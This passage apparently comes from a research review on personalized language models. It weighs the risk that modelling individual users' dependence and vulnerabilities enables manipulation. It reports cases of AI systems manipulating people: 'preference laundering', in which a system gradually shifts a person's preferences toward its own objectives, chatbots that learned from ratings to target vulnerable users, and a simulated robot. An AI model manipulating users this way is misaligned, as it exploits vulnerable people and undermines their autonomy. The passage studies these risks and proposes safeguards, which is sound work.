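A model that can detect dependence can also help someone exploit it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models of individual users but concedes that a system that models a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor manipulation to them. The system could also gradually shift the person's preferences to suit its own objectives, which the paper calls "preference laundering".

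Carroll and colleagues answer a version of this objection by arguing that influencing people is already easy without a formal model, because a company can reward its system for the outcome it wants. Avoiding unwanted influence is much harder, they argue, and designers cannot do it if they ignore that people change. Williams and colleagues' experiments support this argument, since their chatbots learned from ratings alone to target vulnerable users.

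That is a good argument for studying influence, but it gives less support to keeping a score for every user. A list of people who cannot cope without a product would be valuable to anyone setting the product's price, and the list could still exist after the team that compiled it for safety reasons has gone. An accurate model also makes manipulation more effective, as it did for Guo and colleagues' simulated robot.

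The seriousness of the objection depends on who needs the estimate. For dependence, the agent often doesn't need one about each user. An operator can choose a default style from randomised trials, have an overseer penalise forecast harm, and check the results on a sample of users who have agreed to take part, all without keeping a list of dependent customers. For trust, the benefits that Srinivasan and Thomason found came from adapting to the user at the moment of the decision, so the agent needs an estimate of how much that person trusts it. It needs this estimate only during the session, and the operator can delete it afterwards.
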